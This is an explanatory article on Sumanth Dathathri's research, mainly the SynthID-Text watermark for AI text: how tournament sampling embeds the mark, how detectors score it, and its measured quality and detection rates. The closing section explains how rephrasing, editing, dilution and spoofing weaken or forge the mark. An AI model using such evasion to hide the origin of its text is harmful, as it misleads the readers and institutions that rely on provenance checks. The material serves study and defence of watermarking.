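# Sumanth Dathathri: SynthID-Text watermarking and the provenance of AI text

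## Who is Sumanth Dathathri, and what did he work on before watermarking?

Sumanth Dathathri is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and the first author of the paper that introduced SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-written text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, by Dathathri, See and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in October 2024. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers do not notice but software with the right secret key can measure. Dathathri began his research in a different field, and the earliest papers in his doctoral thesis, which date from 2017, are about robots and control software.

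### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, sometimes a single character. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

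Whoever runs the model can adjust the probabilities before sampling a token. A low "temperature" makes likely tokens even more likely, and "top-k" sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. The next-token distribution is the set of probabilities after such adjustments.

Entropy measures how spread out that distribution is. It is usually calculated as $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits, and the first token is almost always drawn. Entropy is very low after "The Eiffel Tower stands in" and high after "My favourite thing about the summer was". Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. Low entropy is a problem for a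 watermark that works by influencing which token is drawn, because it has no choice to influence when only one token is realistic.

### A thesis about guarantees

Dathathri earned his doctorate under Richard Murray at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), defending his thesis on 2 March 2020. The thesis, *Scalable Synthesis and Verification* (Dathathri, 2020), addresses the spread of autonomous systems, from self-driving cars to dialogue agents, that mostly lack guarantees of correct behavior. To get a formal guarantee, engineers can generate a controller directly from a precise specification, so that it is correct by construction (synthesis), or prove that a finished system meets the specification (verification). Both methods require much more computation as systems grow, and both usually need an accurate model of the surroundings, which nobody has for roads with human drivers.

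The thesis presents several ways to reduce the computation required. For synthesis, it splits one large problem into independent parts that computers can solve in parallel. For a restricted class of specifications, this method finds a correct controller whenever one exists. The more general version never returns a wrong controller, but it can miss one that exists. For verification, the thesis replaces complicated components, such as the lookup tables in a cruise control, with simpler ones that provably include every behavior of the original. It also uses recorded driving data to derive probabilistic guarantees for a lane change.

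The last part covers neural networks, and one of its test cases is language generation. It draws on a paper that Dathathri led, with co-authors including Johannes Welbl, Po-Sen Huang, Sven Gowal and Pushmeet Kohli. He worked with all four before the watermark, and they also co-wrote the *Nature* paper on SynthID-Text with him.

In his acknowledgements, Dathathri thanks Murray for supporting time away from Caltech and Jason Yosinski for being a mentor. Yosinski worked at Uber AI, the ride-hailing company's research group, where Dathathri was an intern when he did his first well-documented work on large language models.

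### Steering GPT-2 without retraining it

In 2019, making a language model write on a chosen topic or in a chosen mood usually meant retraining it or building a new one with the controls fixed in advance. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) left the model unchanged and attached a tiny second model to it. According to the paper's note on contributions, Dathathri conceived the project with Rosanne Liu and Yosinski, led it, implemented the method and ran all the modelling experiments.

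The idea behind the method, PPLM for short, is a piece of probability theory. A language model supplies $p(x)$, the probability of a text $x$. The user wants $p(x \mid a)$, the probability of a text given an attribute $a$ such as "positive" or "about science". By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x).$$

The first factor is an existing model, here OpenAI's GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. The second is the attribute model, which estimates how well a text fits the attribute. It can be either a one-layer classifier with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute or a list of words. With a list, the score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token.

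For every token, the program then goes through these steps:

1. GPT-2 runs as usual. For each earlier token it keeps stored activations, and these are the only route by which the past affects what comes next. The attribute model computes its score.
2. The program works out in which direction to change the stored activations so that the score rises (the gradient), and shifts them a little that way. It does this 3 to 10 times.
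3. GPT-2 runs again from the altered activations and gives a new next-token distribution.
4. The program samples a token from it and starts over.

On its own, this would soon produce gibberish that scores well on the attribute model. PPLM limits this in two ways. First, it adds to the gradient step a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the altered and original predictions, which measures how much the two distributions differ. Second, it samples from a blend of the two distributions, proportional to $\tilde p^{\,\gamma} p^{\,1-\gamma}$, where $\tilde p$ is the altered distribution, $p$ is the original, and $\gamma$ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. PPLM can also generate several passages, discard the repetitive ones and keep the one with the best attribute score.

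Human annotators judged the results with and without each ingredient:

| Method | On topic | Right sentiment | Fluency, topic test (1–5) | Fluency, sentiment test (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.60 | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 39.6% | 3.39 | 2.79 |
| Steering and ranking | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.52 | 3.29 |

Steering accounts for nearly all the improvement in getting texts on topic. For sentiment, writing several passages and picking the best works about as well as steering, and steering on its own lowers fluency by three quarters of a point. Results also vary widely by topic. The share of texts on topic rose from 8.3% to 64.4% for computers, but only from 4.4% to 27.2% for the military. Some of the successes are odd, such as a passage about a chickenpox epidemic written as a negative continuation of "The chicken".

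Still, this was a good result for such a small addition. In direct comparisons, PPLM did about as well as CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained specifically for this kind of control. PPLM scored 56.0% on topic and 70.0% on sentiment, while CTRL scored 50.0% and 76.7%.

PPLM generates text more slowly than GPT-2 alone, which needs one forward pass per token. For each token, PPLM adds 3 to 10 rounds of updates, each with a backward pass through the network, and then runs the model again. Generating several passages and choosing among them multiplies the computation further.

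### Proving that a network cannot be fooled

By October 2020 Dathathri was at DeepMind and working again on the subject of his thesis. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) worked on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Trying many such changes can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out. Stronger attacks later broke several defences that had looked solid in tests.

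Verifying a network means proving that a statement holds for every input in some range. For example, suppose each pixel of an image can change by at most $\epsilon$, and let $\phi$ be the network's score for a wrong label minus its score for the right one. If the maximum of $\phi$ is below zero for every wrong label, no change of that size can make the network choose a wrong label for that image. Finding the exact maximum can take time exponential in the size of the network, so practical methods compute an upper bound on it. A negative bound proves that the maximum is below zero, but a positive bound is inconclusive because the true maximum may still be negative.

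The paper made tighter bounds practical to compute. Many networks consist of units that compute $y = \max(z, 0)$, which is equivalent to three conditions: $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y - z) \le 0$. Quadratic conditions like these lead to a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that gives much tighter bounds than the linear approximations then in common use. Earlier solvers needed memory that grew with the fourth power of the number of neurons, or about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 of them. The new solver's memory grows in proportion to the size of the network. Every candidate solution it considers gives a valid bound, so it can stop at any point and still have a proof.

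The team tested it on networks trained without verification in mind. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the share of images that one network provably classified correctly under attack rose from 0.4% with the linear method to 87.8% with the new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it rose from 5.8% to 39.6%. When actually attacked, the networks classified 95.2% of the MNIST images and 53.0% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the true shares lie between the proven figures and those measured under attack.

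These networks were small, with at most about 2 million parameters, and a single proof could take three hours on a graphics processor. The bounds were also looser for larger networks. For the larger CIFAR-10 network trained in a similar way, the method proved 32.8% of images robust, while 64.0% survived the attacks. GPT-2, with 345 million parameters, was far too large for the method. Dathathri's first place on this paper is little evidence of his share of the work, because he is one of five equal first authors listed alphabetically.

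### What happened when PPLM met toxic text

The PPLM team had already tried their method on insults and hate speech, using the gradient of a toxicity classifier to steer the model away from toxic text. On prompts designed to provoke racist output, the share of toxic continuations fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On plain prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

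Two years later, Dathathri was one of six equal first authors of *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021), a much harder test of PPLM. The team used a model with 1.4 billion parameters to compare PPLM with two blunter methods: removing toxic documents from the training data and filtering the model's output. They scored toxicity automatically with Perspective API, a classifier built for online comments. The model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and the team counted how often at least one was toxic.

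On toxic prompts, the untreated model failed 87% of the time. PPLM reduced this to 76%, and a plain output filter, which draws up to four continuations and keeps the first that a separate classifier rates as clean, reduced it to 31%. All three methods together reduced it to 8%. Welbl and colleagues call both PPLM and the filter highly effective. PPLM did better on harmless prompts, reducing the failure rate from 44% to 25%, but the filter reduced it to 5%. The comparison is slightly uneven because PPLM was so slow that the team ran it on a tenth as many prompts.

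More importantly, most of the continuations that still scored as very toxic after strong treatment were false alarms, although human raters agreed that the treated models were less toxic on average. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations flagged as toxic contained the word "gay". Pushing the score lower might therefore only have taught models to avoid writing about certain people. The team did find that treatment made the models worse at predicting all text, but especially text about women and ethnic minorities and text in African-American English. They measured this mainly on models with filtered training data, so it is weaker evidence against PPLM. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) similarly reports that detoxified models write worse continuations of African-American English.

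PPLM has fallen out of use. Developers now steer models during training, especially with human judgements, instead of during generation, and a user who wants a cheerful paragraph about potatoes can just ask for one. Research on detoxification continued with other methods. *UniDetox* (2025), for instance, distils a "detoxifying" text from one GPT-2 model and uses it to detoxify three larger models, with no separate tuning for each.

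### Sparrow

DeepMind's own early example of training on human judgements was Sparrow, a chatbot for answering questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and wrote 23 rules for the chatbot, such as not making threats, not giving financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. A practical advantage of separate rules over a general ban on harm is that raters agreed more often about whether a dialogue had broken a specific rule (0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it was harmful in general (0.37).

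Paid raters picked the best of several replies and tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a specific rule. The team used these data to train models that predicted which replies people would prefer and which would break a rule, then used reinforcement learning to push Sparrow towards replies that scored well on both measures. Sparrow could also search Google and show a passage as evidence. For each answer, it drafted eight replies, four with search results and four without, and displayed the one with the highest combined score.

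Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's answers with evidence to be plausible and supported by the passage shown, against 61% for a version of Chinchilla that had only a prompt and always searched. The raters did no outside fact-checking, so a supported answer could still be false. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. The training did not improve how well it followed some rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice, and on one standard test it made the model more likely to favour stereotyped answers.

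Dathathri's part in Sparrow looks small. The paper has 34 authors, and its detailed statement of contributions lists him only under "Exploratory experiments", with ten others.

### The move to watermarking

His role in SynthID-Text is much larger. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) names Dathathri and Pushmeet Kohli as the leaders of the text watermarking project. Like PPLM, SynthID-Text works while the model generates text and needs no retraining. But it changes only how the next token is chosen, using a procedure called tournament sampling, without changing the model's activations, so it requires far less computation than PPLM.

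Google DeepMind also credits key research and engineering work on the project to Vandana Bachani, Sumedh Ghaisas, Po-Sen Huang, Rob McAdam, Abigail See and Johannes Welbl, and thanks Huang and Welbl for helping to start it. All six are among the 24 authors of the *Nature* paper, which lists Dathathri first and Kohli last.

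## How does SynthID-Text put a watermark into text and find it again?

A generative watermark has three parts. A random seed generator produces a number for each token the model is about to write. A sampling algorithm uses that number to choose the token, and a scoring function later measures how closely the tokens of a finished text follow the numbers. Dathathri and colleagues took the seed generator for SynthID-Text from earlier work and developed a new sampling algorithm, called tournament sampling.

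The seed generator hashes the last four tokens together with the watermarking key, which is a secret number. A hash function gives a result that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The seeds therefore look random to people without the key, but anyone who has it can recompute them from the text without the prompt or the language model.

### Two earlier watermarks

In his November 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, outlined a watermark that uses such seeds. The OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype. Aaronson gave the full rule in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a probability $p_i$, and the hash gives it a pseudorandom number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The program writes the token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$.

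Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is cold and", and the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. If the hash gives "grey" 0.5 and "overcast" 0.7, the results are $0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.31$ and $0.7^{1/0.4} \approx 0.41$, so the program writes "overcast". Over all possible values of $r$, the program still picks "grey" exactly 60% of the time. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of $r$, so a detector can check for the watermark by adding up $\log(1/(1-r))$ over the text. This method is now known as Gumbel sampling. Aaronson calculated that the number of tokens the detector needs grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token, so text with half the entropy must be four times as long.

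Aaronson's prototype scored sequences of five tokens, the same length as SynthID-Text's four tokens of context plus the new one. Longer sequences make the pattern harder to notice, but one changed word then damages more of them.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the other forerunner, the "red list" method, in 2023. For each new token, the method uses the key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then raises the probabilities of the green tokens and samples as usual. He, Shang and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* that the detector only has to count green tokens.

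The red list is simple, but it changes what the model writes, and a stronger mark changes it more. If each word is green half the time and the program doubles the weight of green words, the average probability of "grey" falls from 0.6 to 0.595. With a tenfold boost, it falls to 0.567.

SynthID-Text's g-values of 0 and 1 work much like red and green lists, but in its normal setting the average probabilities stay the same, as they do in Gumbel sampling.

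### The tournament

For each new token, tournament sampling goes through these steps:

1. The program hashes the last four tokens with the key to get a seed.
2. From the seed, it computes $m$ g-values for each candidate token, one for each round of the tournament. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. It draws $2^m$ candidates from the next-token distribution. A likely token can take up many of the places.
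4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first g-value goes through, and a coin flip settles ties. The next round uses the second g-value, and so on until one token is left.

Raschka's slides on Anthropic's watermark, *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, show a tournament with three rounds and eight places. "Grey" has the g-values 1, 0, 1, "overcast" has 0, 1, 0, "gloomy" has 0, 0, 1 and "cloudy" has 1, 0, 0. In the first round, which compares the first g-values, "grey" beats "overcast" in one match and the other three are ties. The survivors are "cloudy", "overcast" and two copies of "grey". In the second round, one "grey" ties with "cloudy" and wins the coin flip, while "overcast" beats the other "grey". In the final, "grey" beats "overcast" on the third g-value.

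Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, or layers, which would mean drawing more than a billion candidates for every token. In practice, software can skip the draw and compute the effect of each layer directly on the probabilities. With two competitors per match and g-values of 0 or 1, one layer changes the probability of token $x$ from $p(x)$ to

$$p'(x) = p(x)\,\bigl(1 + g(x) - r\bigr),$$

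where $r$ is now the total probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1.

The formula comes from adding up the probabilities of each way a token can win a match. A token with a g-value of 1 beats every token with a 0 and wins half its matches against other tokens with a 1. If it is matched against a copy of itself, it advances whichever copy wins. Its new probability is therefore $p(x)(2 - r)$. A token with a g-value of 0 can only win ties, so its new probability is $p(x)(1 - r)$. The program applies the formula 30 times, with new g-values each time, and draws one token from the final probabilities.

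### One layer, worked through

For "grey" at 0.6 and "overcast" at 0.4, there are four equally likely patterns of g-values:

| g-value of "grey" | g-value of "overcast" | $r$ | New probability of "grey" | New probability of "overcast" | Chance that the winner has a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
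| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

For any one seed, the watermark can change the probabilities a lot. Averaged over the seeds, the probability of "grey" is still exactly 0.6, which is what "non-distortionary" means. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why this holds in general in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*. Both $g(x)$ and $r$ average one half, so the factor $1 + g(x) - r$ averages 1. The g-values of different layers are independent, so this holds for any number of layers.

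The last column shows why the watermark is detectable. The chosen token has an expected g-value of 0.62, compared with 0.5 for a token in unmarked text. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, write the expected value as $(3 - C)/4$, where $C$ is the probability that two draws from the distribution give the same token. Here $C = 0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$.

Predictable text is much harder to mark. Aaronson's example is "The ball rolls down the", where the model gives "hill" a probability of more than 99%. If "hill" has a probability of 0.99 and one other word has 0.01, a layer that favours only the other word lowers "hill" to 0.9801, and a layer that favours only "hill" raises it to 0.9999. The expected g-value is 0.505, which is 0.005 higher than in unmarked text. The advantage for "grey" and "overcast" was 0.12, so a one-layer detector would need almost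 600 times as many tokens like "hill" to reach the same confidence.

Each layer also leaves less entropy for the next. After the first layer, the gap between the two words' probabilities is wider on average, and the expected g-value in the second layer is only 0.606. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026), a theoretical paper on layered watermarks, shows that this decline is unavoidable in all existing non-distortionary watermarks of this kind.

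He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* that with infinitely many layers, all the probability would end up on a single token. The key and the context would then completely determine the choice, as they do in Gumbel sampling. With 30 layers, the watermark is slightly weaker than Gumbel sampling by their measure of strength, which assumes a detector that knows the model's probabilities. Real detectors don't know those probabilities, so this result doesn't show which watermark is easier to find in practice.

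### Finding the watermark

The detector splits the text into tokens, recomputes the seed at each position and looks up the g-values of the token that is actually there. The simplest score is their mean over all $T$ tokens and $m$ layers:

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the seed at position $t$.

A text of 200 tokens with 30 layers has 6,000 g-values, and in unmarked text about 3,000 of them should be 1. If all 6,000 are independent, the standard deviation of their mean is $0.5/\sqrt{6000} \approx 0.0065$. A detector that flags texts scoring above $0.5 + 2.33 \times 0.0065 \approx 0.515$, or about 3,090 ones, would then have a false-positive rate of 1%. It would usually miss a marked text made up entirely of choices as predictable as "hill", because its expected score is at most 0.505.

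The independence assumption is not quite right, because a text that repeats a phrase also repeats its g-values. The text then has fewer than 6,000 independent values, and unmarked texts can cross the threshold more than 1% of the time. One remedy is to count each context only once. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, did this for a 5,454-token document with a Gumbel watermark and four-token contexts, and left out 231 positions. Dathathri and colleagues avoid the assumption in their experiments by scoring a large set of human-written answers and setting the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it.

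Another weakness of the plain mean is that it treats all layers equally, even though late layers carry little evidence and as much random noise as early ones. Omidi and colleagues prove that adding layers makes detection by the mean score easier at first, then harder. A weighted mean reduces the problem by giving early layers more weight. In the version that *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) adapts for longer hidden messages, the weights fall linearly from 10 for the first layer to 1 for the last, before rescaling.

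The Bayesian score estimates the probability that a text carries the watermark by comparing how likely the observed g-values are with and without a watermark. If a match is between two different tokens, the winner has a g-value of 1 with probability 3/4. If both tokens are the same, the probability is 1/2, as in unmarked text. The detector has no record of the matches, so it learns from marked and unmarked examples to estimate how often different tokens were matched in each layer, and it bases each estimate partly on the token's g-values in earlier layers.

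For a first-layer choice like "grey" or "overcast", a g-value of 1 multiplies the odds that the text is watermarked by $0.62/0.5 = 1.24$, and a g-value of 0 multiplies them by 0.76. For a predictable word like "hill", both factors are within about 1% of 1. A detector with information about which choices were open could ignore most of the noise from predictable words. The Bayesian score only approximates this, because it uses learned typical patterns and doesn't have access to the model's probabilities for the text.

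Dathathri and colleagues use the Bayesian score for their main results, but it has to be trained. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, rejects this score because its results depend on the training texts and because legal uses need firm control of false positives, which can amount to wrongful accusations. It instead uses a standard statistical test on the g-values. SynthID-Text also has scores of this type, which give a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high. According to the documentation for Google DeepMind's published code, the weighted mean is the option that needs no training, and suitable thresholds depend on the length of the text.

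### What "non-distortionary" guarantees

The worked example shows only the weakest form of non-distortion, which covers a single token. This form assumes a fresh random seed for each choice, but the same four tokens always give the same seed. If "today is cold and" appears five times in an answer and its g-values favour "overcast", they do so all five times. Such repeated biases can make a model repeat the same text over and over.

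SynthID-Text uses repeated context masking, a technique from earlier work by Zhengmian Hu and colleagues. The program keeps a list of the contexts it has already used for marking. When one comes up again, it samples the next token without a watermark. This gives single-sequence non-distortion, which means that, averaged over the possible keys, each complete answer is exactly as probable as it would be without the watermark.

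The guarantee covers one answer at a time. If two people send the same prompt, their answers start from the same contexts and lean towards the same words, so they are more alike than two unmarked answers would be. The program can reduce this similarity by also storing the contexts from earlier answers, but this adds storage and checking, and it leaves fewer tokens marked, which makes the watermark harder to detect. Dathathri and colleagues mostly store contexts for one answer only.

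*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) finds that in the reference code in Transformers, a widely used software library, the list of contexts already seen starts empty and leaves out the prompt. If an answer copies four tokens from the prompt, the program treats them as a new context and watermarks the token that follows.

SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, which puts more than two competitors in each match. With three, a layer that favours only "overcast" gives that word a probability of 0.784, and a layer that favours only "grey" gives "grey" a probability of 0.936. The winner's expected g-value rises from 0.62 to 0.68, which makes the watermark stronger. But the average probability of "grey" falls from 0.6 to 0.588, and such shifts can build up over many layers.

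### Watermarking at production speed

Large services often generate text with speculative sampling, which uses a small model to speed up a large one. The small "draft" model proposes the next few tokens, and the large "target" model checks them all in parallel. If the draft model gave a token probability $q$ and the target model gives it $p$, the program accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability under the target model than under the draft model.

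For example, the draft model might give "grey" a probability of 0.8 and "overcast" 0.2, while the target model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The program always accepts a drafted "overcast", but it accepts a drafted "grey" only three times out of four and otherwise writes "overcast". "Grey" therefore appears with probability $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, the same as if the target model had worked alone, and the program accepts 80% of the drafted words.

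A watermark complicates this because it changes the probabilities that the program compares. Dathathri and colleagues offer two solutions. The high-detectability version keeps the watermark at full strength, but the target model may reject more drafts, which slows generation. The fast version keeps the usual acceptance rate for any watermark that is non-distortionary for single tokens, but the watermark may be weaker.

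The fast version has a weaker watermark because accepted drafts and replacement tokens carry different sets of g-values. The detector can't determine from the finished text which set produced a given token, and the values from the wrong set are noise. The Bayesian score for this version combines the evidence from both sets, weighted by how often the target model usually accepts drafts, so it always includes some noise.

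In 2024, Zhengmian Hu and Heng Huang proved that no method can always have both the highest acceptance rate and a fully preserved watermark. They count a watermark as preserved only if each token follows one particular watermarked distribution exactly. He, Li and colleagues instead measure how strongly each token depends on the key, and by that measure they can have both. In their method, the random number used to decide whether to accept a draft also comes from the key, so the detector can recompute it to help infer where each token came from. In tests with 30-layer tournament sampling, the method kept the acceptance rate of ordinary speculative sampling, and its detector found more of the marked texts than the older Bayesian method did. At 200 tokens, the detector came close to an ideal one that always knows which set of g-values to use.

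## How well does the watermark work, and where does it fail?

Google tested the watermark on Gemini users. Its servers sent a random fraction of queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to the same model without it. Users could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any answer. Over about 20 million responses, Dathathri and colleagues found that the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Google then turned the watermark on in Gemini and Gemini Advanced.

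Random routing makes this good evidence, because the two groups should differ only in the watermark. But both rates are shares of the ratings given, so they exclude people who read an answer without rating it. If one response in fifty was rated, each group would have about 200,000 ratings, enough to detect a change of more than roughly 0.3 percentage points in the thumbs-up rate. That would rule out all but a small general loss of quality. A loss confined to a small group of queries, such as requests for poems, could still go unnoticed in the average.

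Dathathri and colleagues concede that the watermark makes separate answers more alike. Ratings of single answers also can't reveal this side effect, and a user who asks only once has no second answer to compare. *TextSeal*, the paper on Meta's competing watermark, lists brainstorming and programs that pick the best of many answers as uses that this kind of watermark could harm.

### Do marked answers read worse?

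The Google DeepMind team also ran a smaller study and published its data. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that need explanations of several sentences. The answers came from Gemma 7B-IT, an open Google model with 7 billion parameters. Raters had no significant preference for either version on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

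Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that any difference is small. Meta's researchers did the stricter test on their own watermark, which, like SynthID-Text, is non-distortionary for single tokens. Over 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, they estimated that the net preference for watermarked text was between −0.6 and +1.4 percentage points.

They also tested SynthID-Text itself, using a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The model attempted 5,000 maths problems, and the team kept the solutions that had a correct answer and no long repeated passages. With SynthID-Text, 48.2% passed this filter, compared with 48.0% without a watermark and 39.8% with Gumbel sampling, which is prone to loops.

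Statistical measures do pick up small changes. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*, tested nine watermarks in six languages on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, or how poorly a reference model predicts a text. SynthID-Text shifted the median by 0.46 on average, compared with 1.31 for Gumbel sampling and 1.29 for the red-list method. This is consistent with the proof that SynthID-Text is non-distortionary, because the proof covers the average over all possible keys and these texts were generated with particular ones.

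### How often does the detector find the mark?

Dathathri and colleagues tested detection on answers to ELI5 questions from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, allowing 1% false positives. At the same text length, SynthID-Text detected more of the watermarked answers than Gumbel sampling did. The gap was widest at low temperatures and small at high ones. The team also compared SynthID-Text's distortionary setting with Soft Red List, a version of the red-list method. For the same effect on text quality, SynthID-Text detected substantially more of the 200-token texts.

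The detector can also leave a text undecided when the score is unclear. In one test, the team required it to find 95% of marked texts with 1% false positives among the texts it judged, and counted how many it left undecided. Leaving texts undecided lowers the error rate without adding any evidence, so a teacher checking a short essay with an unclear score would get no verdict.

These results date from 2024, use models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and come from the team that built the watermark. Others have since tested it on open models:

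| Source | Text | False-positive rate | Marked texts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Shang and colleagues | 200 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 1% | 97.2% |
| He, Shang and colleagues | 200 tokens, temperature 0.3 | 1% | 41.2% |
| He, Shang and colleagues | 400 tokens, temperature 0.3 | 1% | 55.6% |
| Park and colleagues | up to 256 tokens, six languages | 5% | 99.3% |
| *More Haste, Less Speed* | 150 tokens, two models | 0.1% | 73–75% |
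| *More Haste, Less Speed* | 250 tokens, two models | 0.1% | 92–94% |

The watermark works well on ordinary prose of a few hundred tokens, and badly when the model has few choices for the next word. Later tests disagree on whether it beats Gumbel sampling. Park and colleagues detected 99.3% of the texts marked with SynthID-Text and 97.8% of those marked with Gumbel sampling. But in tests by He, Shang and colleagues at 200 tokens, the detector missed 2.8% of SynthID-Text texts and 0.6% of Gumbel texts at temperature 0.7, and 58.8% and 18.5% at temperature 0.3. Gumbel sampling also did better when Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, had language models rewrite existing texts with different watermarks.

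The choice of detector may explain part of the disagreement. Dathathri and colleagues used their trained Bayesian score, while He, Shang and colleagues used simpler scores that need no training. SynthID-Text's advantage in detection may therefore depend partly on the trained score. It produces more varied text whichever score is used, because plain Gumbel sampling gives the same answer every time to the same prompt.

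The watermark barely slows text generation. On four of Google's TPU v5e chips, Gemma 7B-IT took 15.527 milliseconds per token without the watermark and 15.615 with a 30-layer watermark, an increase of 0.57%. The Gumbel sampling and Soft Red List watermarks added 0.26% and 0.28%. In 2026, Meta tested a 10-layer watermark on a single Nvidia H200 and measured an overhead of 1.1% for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.4% for one with 27 billion. The watermark adds about the same amount of work per token regardless of model size, so the relative overhead is smaller for larger models.

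### Where the watermark fails

Short or predictable text is hard to watermark. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a policy guide for the Brookings Institution, Srinivasan (2024) explains that a children's story is easy to mark, code and maths homework are harder, and a copy of the Declaration of Independence is impossible, because there is only one correct way to write it. Fernandez and colleagues likewise found that most watermarks work poorly on code, where choosing tokens more freely soon breaks the program.

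Better statistics recover some of the loss. At temperature 0.3, a chi-squared test, which uses the whole spread of scores instead of their sum, reduced the share of missed texts from 58.8% to 36.4% at 200 tokens and from 44.4% to 10.4% at 400. Part of this gain arises because models repeat themselves at low temperatures, which distorts the spread. Unmarked machine text also repeats itself, so the test may wrongly flag it as watermarked, but He, Shang and colleagues checked false positives on human writing.

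Using more text is the safer way to improve detection. Meta's researchers tested SynthID-Text on maths solutions from the 14-billion-parameter model, which included its long reasoning, and got p-values that averaged around $10^{-14}$ on a logarithmic scale.

Editing a text weakens its watermark. Each g-value depends on a token and the four before it, so one changed word can spoil five positions. If someone changes one token in ten at random, about $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the five-token sequences survive. If they change one in five, 33% survive, which is often still enough for detection. He, Shang and colleagues found that, for text generated at temperature 1.0, the detector missed 2.9% of texts after they randomly deleted a tenth of the words and 6.0% after they deleted a fifth. Replacing words with synonyms did slightly less harm.

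*More Haste, Less Speed* reports tests in which the detector missed most watermarked texts after another language model had completely rephrased them. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but reply that paraphrasing usually changes the text significantly. That reply is fair for a poem but weak for a homework essay, where the student only needs to keep the content. Srinivasan's more modest goal is to make evading detection enough trouble that most AI text stays identifiable.

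Mixing marked text with unmarked text also weakens detection, even when no one intends to deceive. Meta's researchers placed 400 marked tokens inside longer unmarked documents, and detectors that scored the whole document could no longer find the mark once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. For a fixed amount of marked text, making the document ten times longer weakens the evidence by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2. A detector can search for marked passages instead, but this means running many tests on one document, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

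Someone who learned enough about the watermark's pattern could forge it, making text look as if it came from Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues list such "spoofing" among the open problems, along with theft and removal of the watermark. The secret key is the main protection. Srinivasan considers forgery a less typical attack than evasion, but it would matter more if courts used watermarks to decide which company was liable for a text. The false-positive rates above count only accidental matches, not deliberate forgeries.

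Even a genuine mark doesn't show who wrote a text, because Claude's marks can appear on human writing that Claude has edited (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*).

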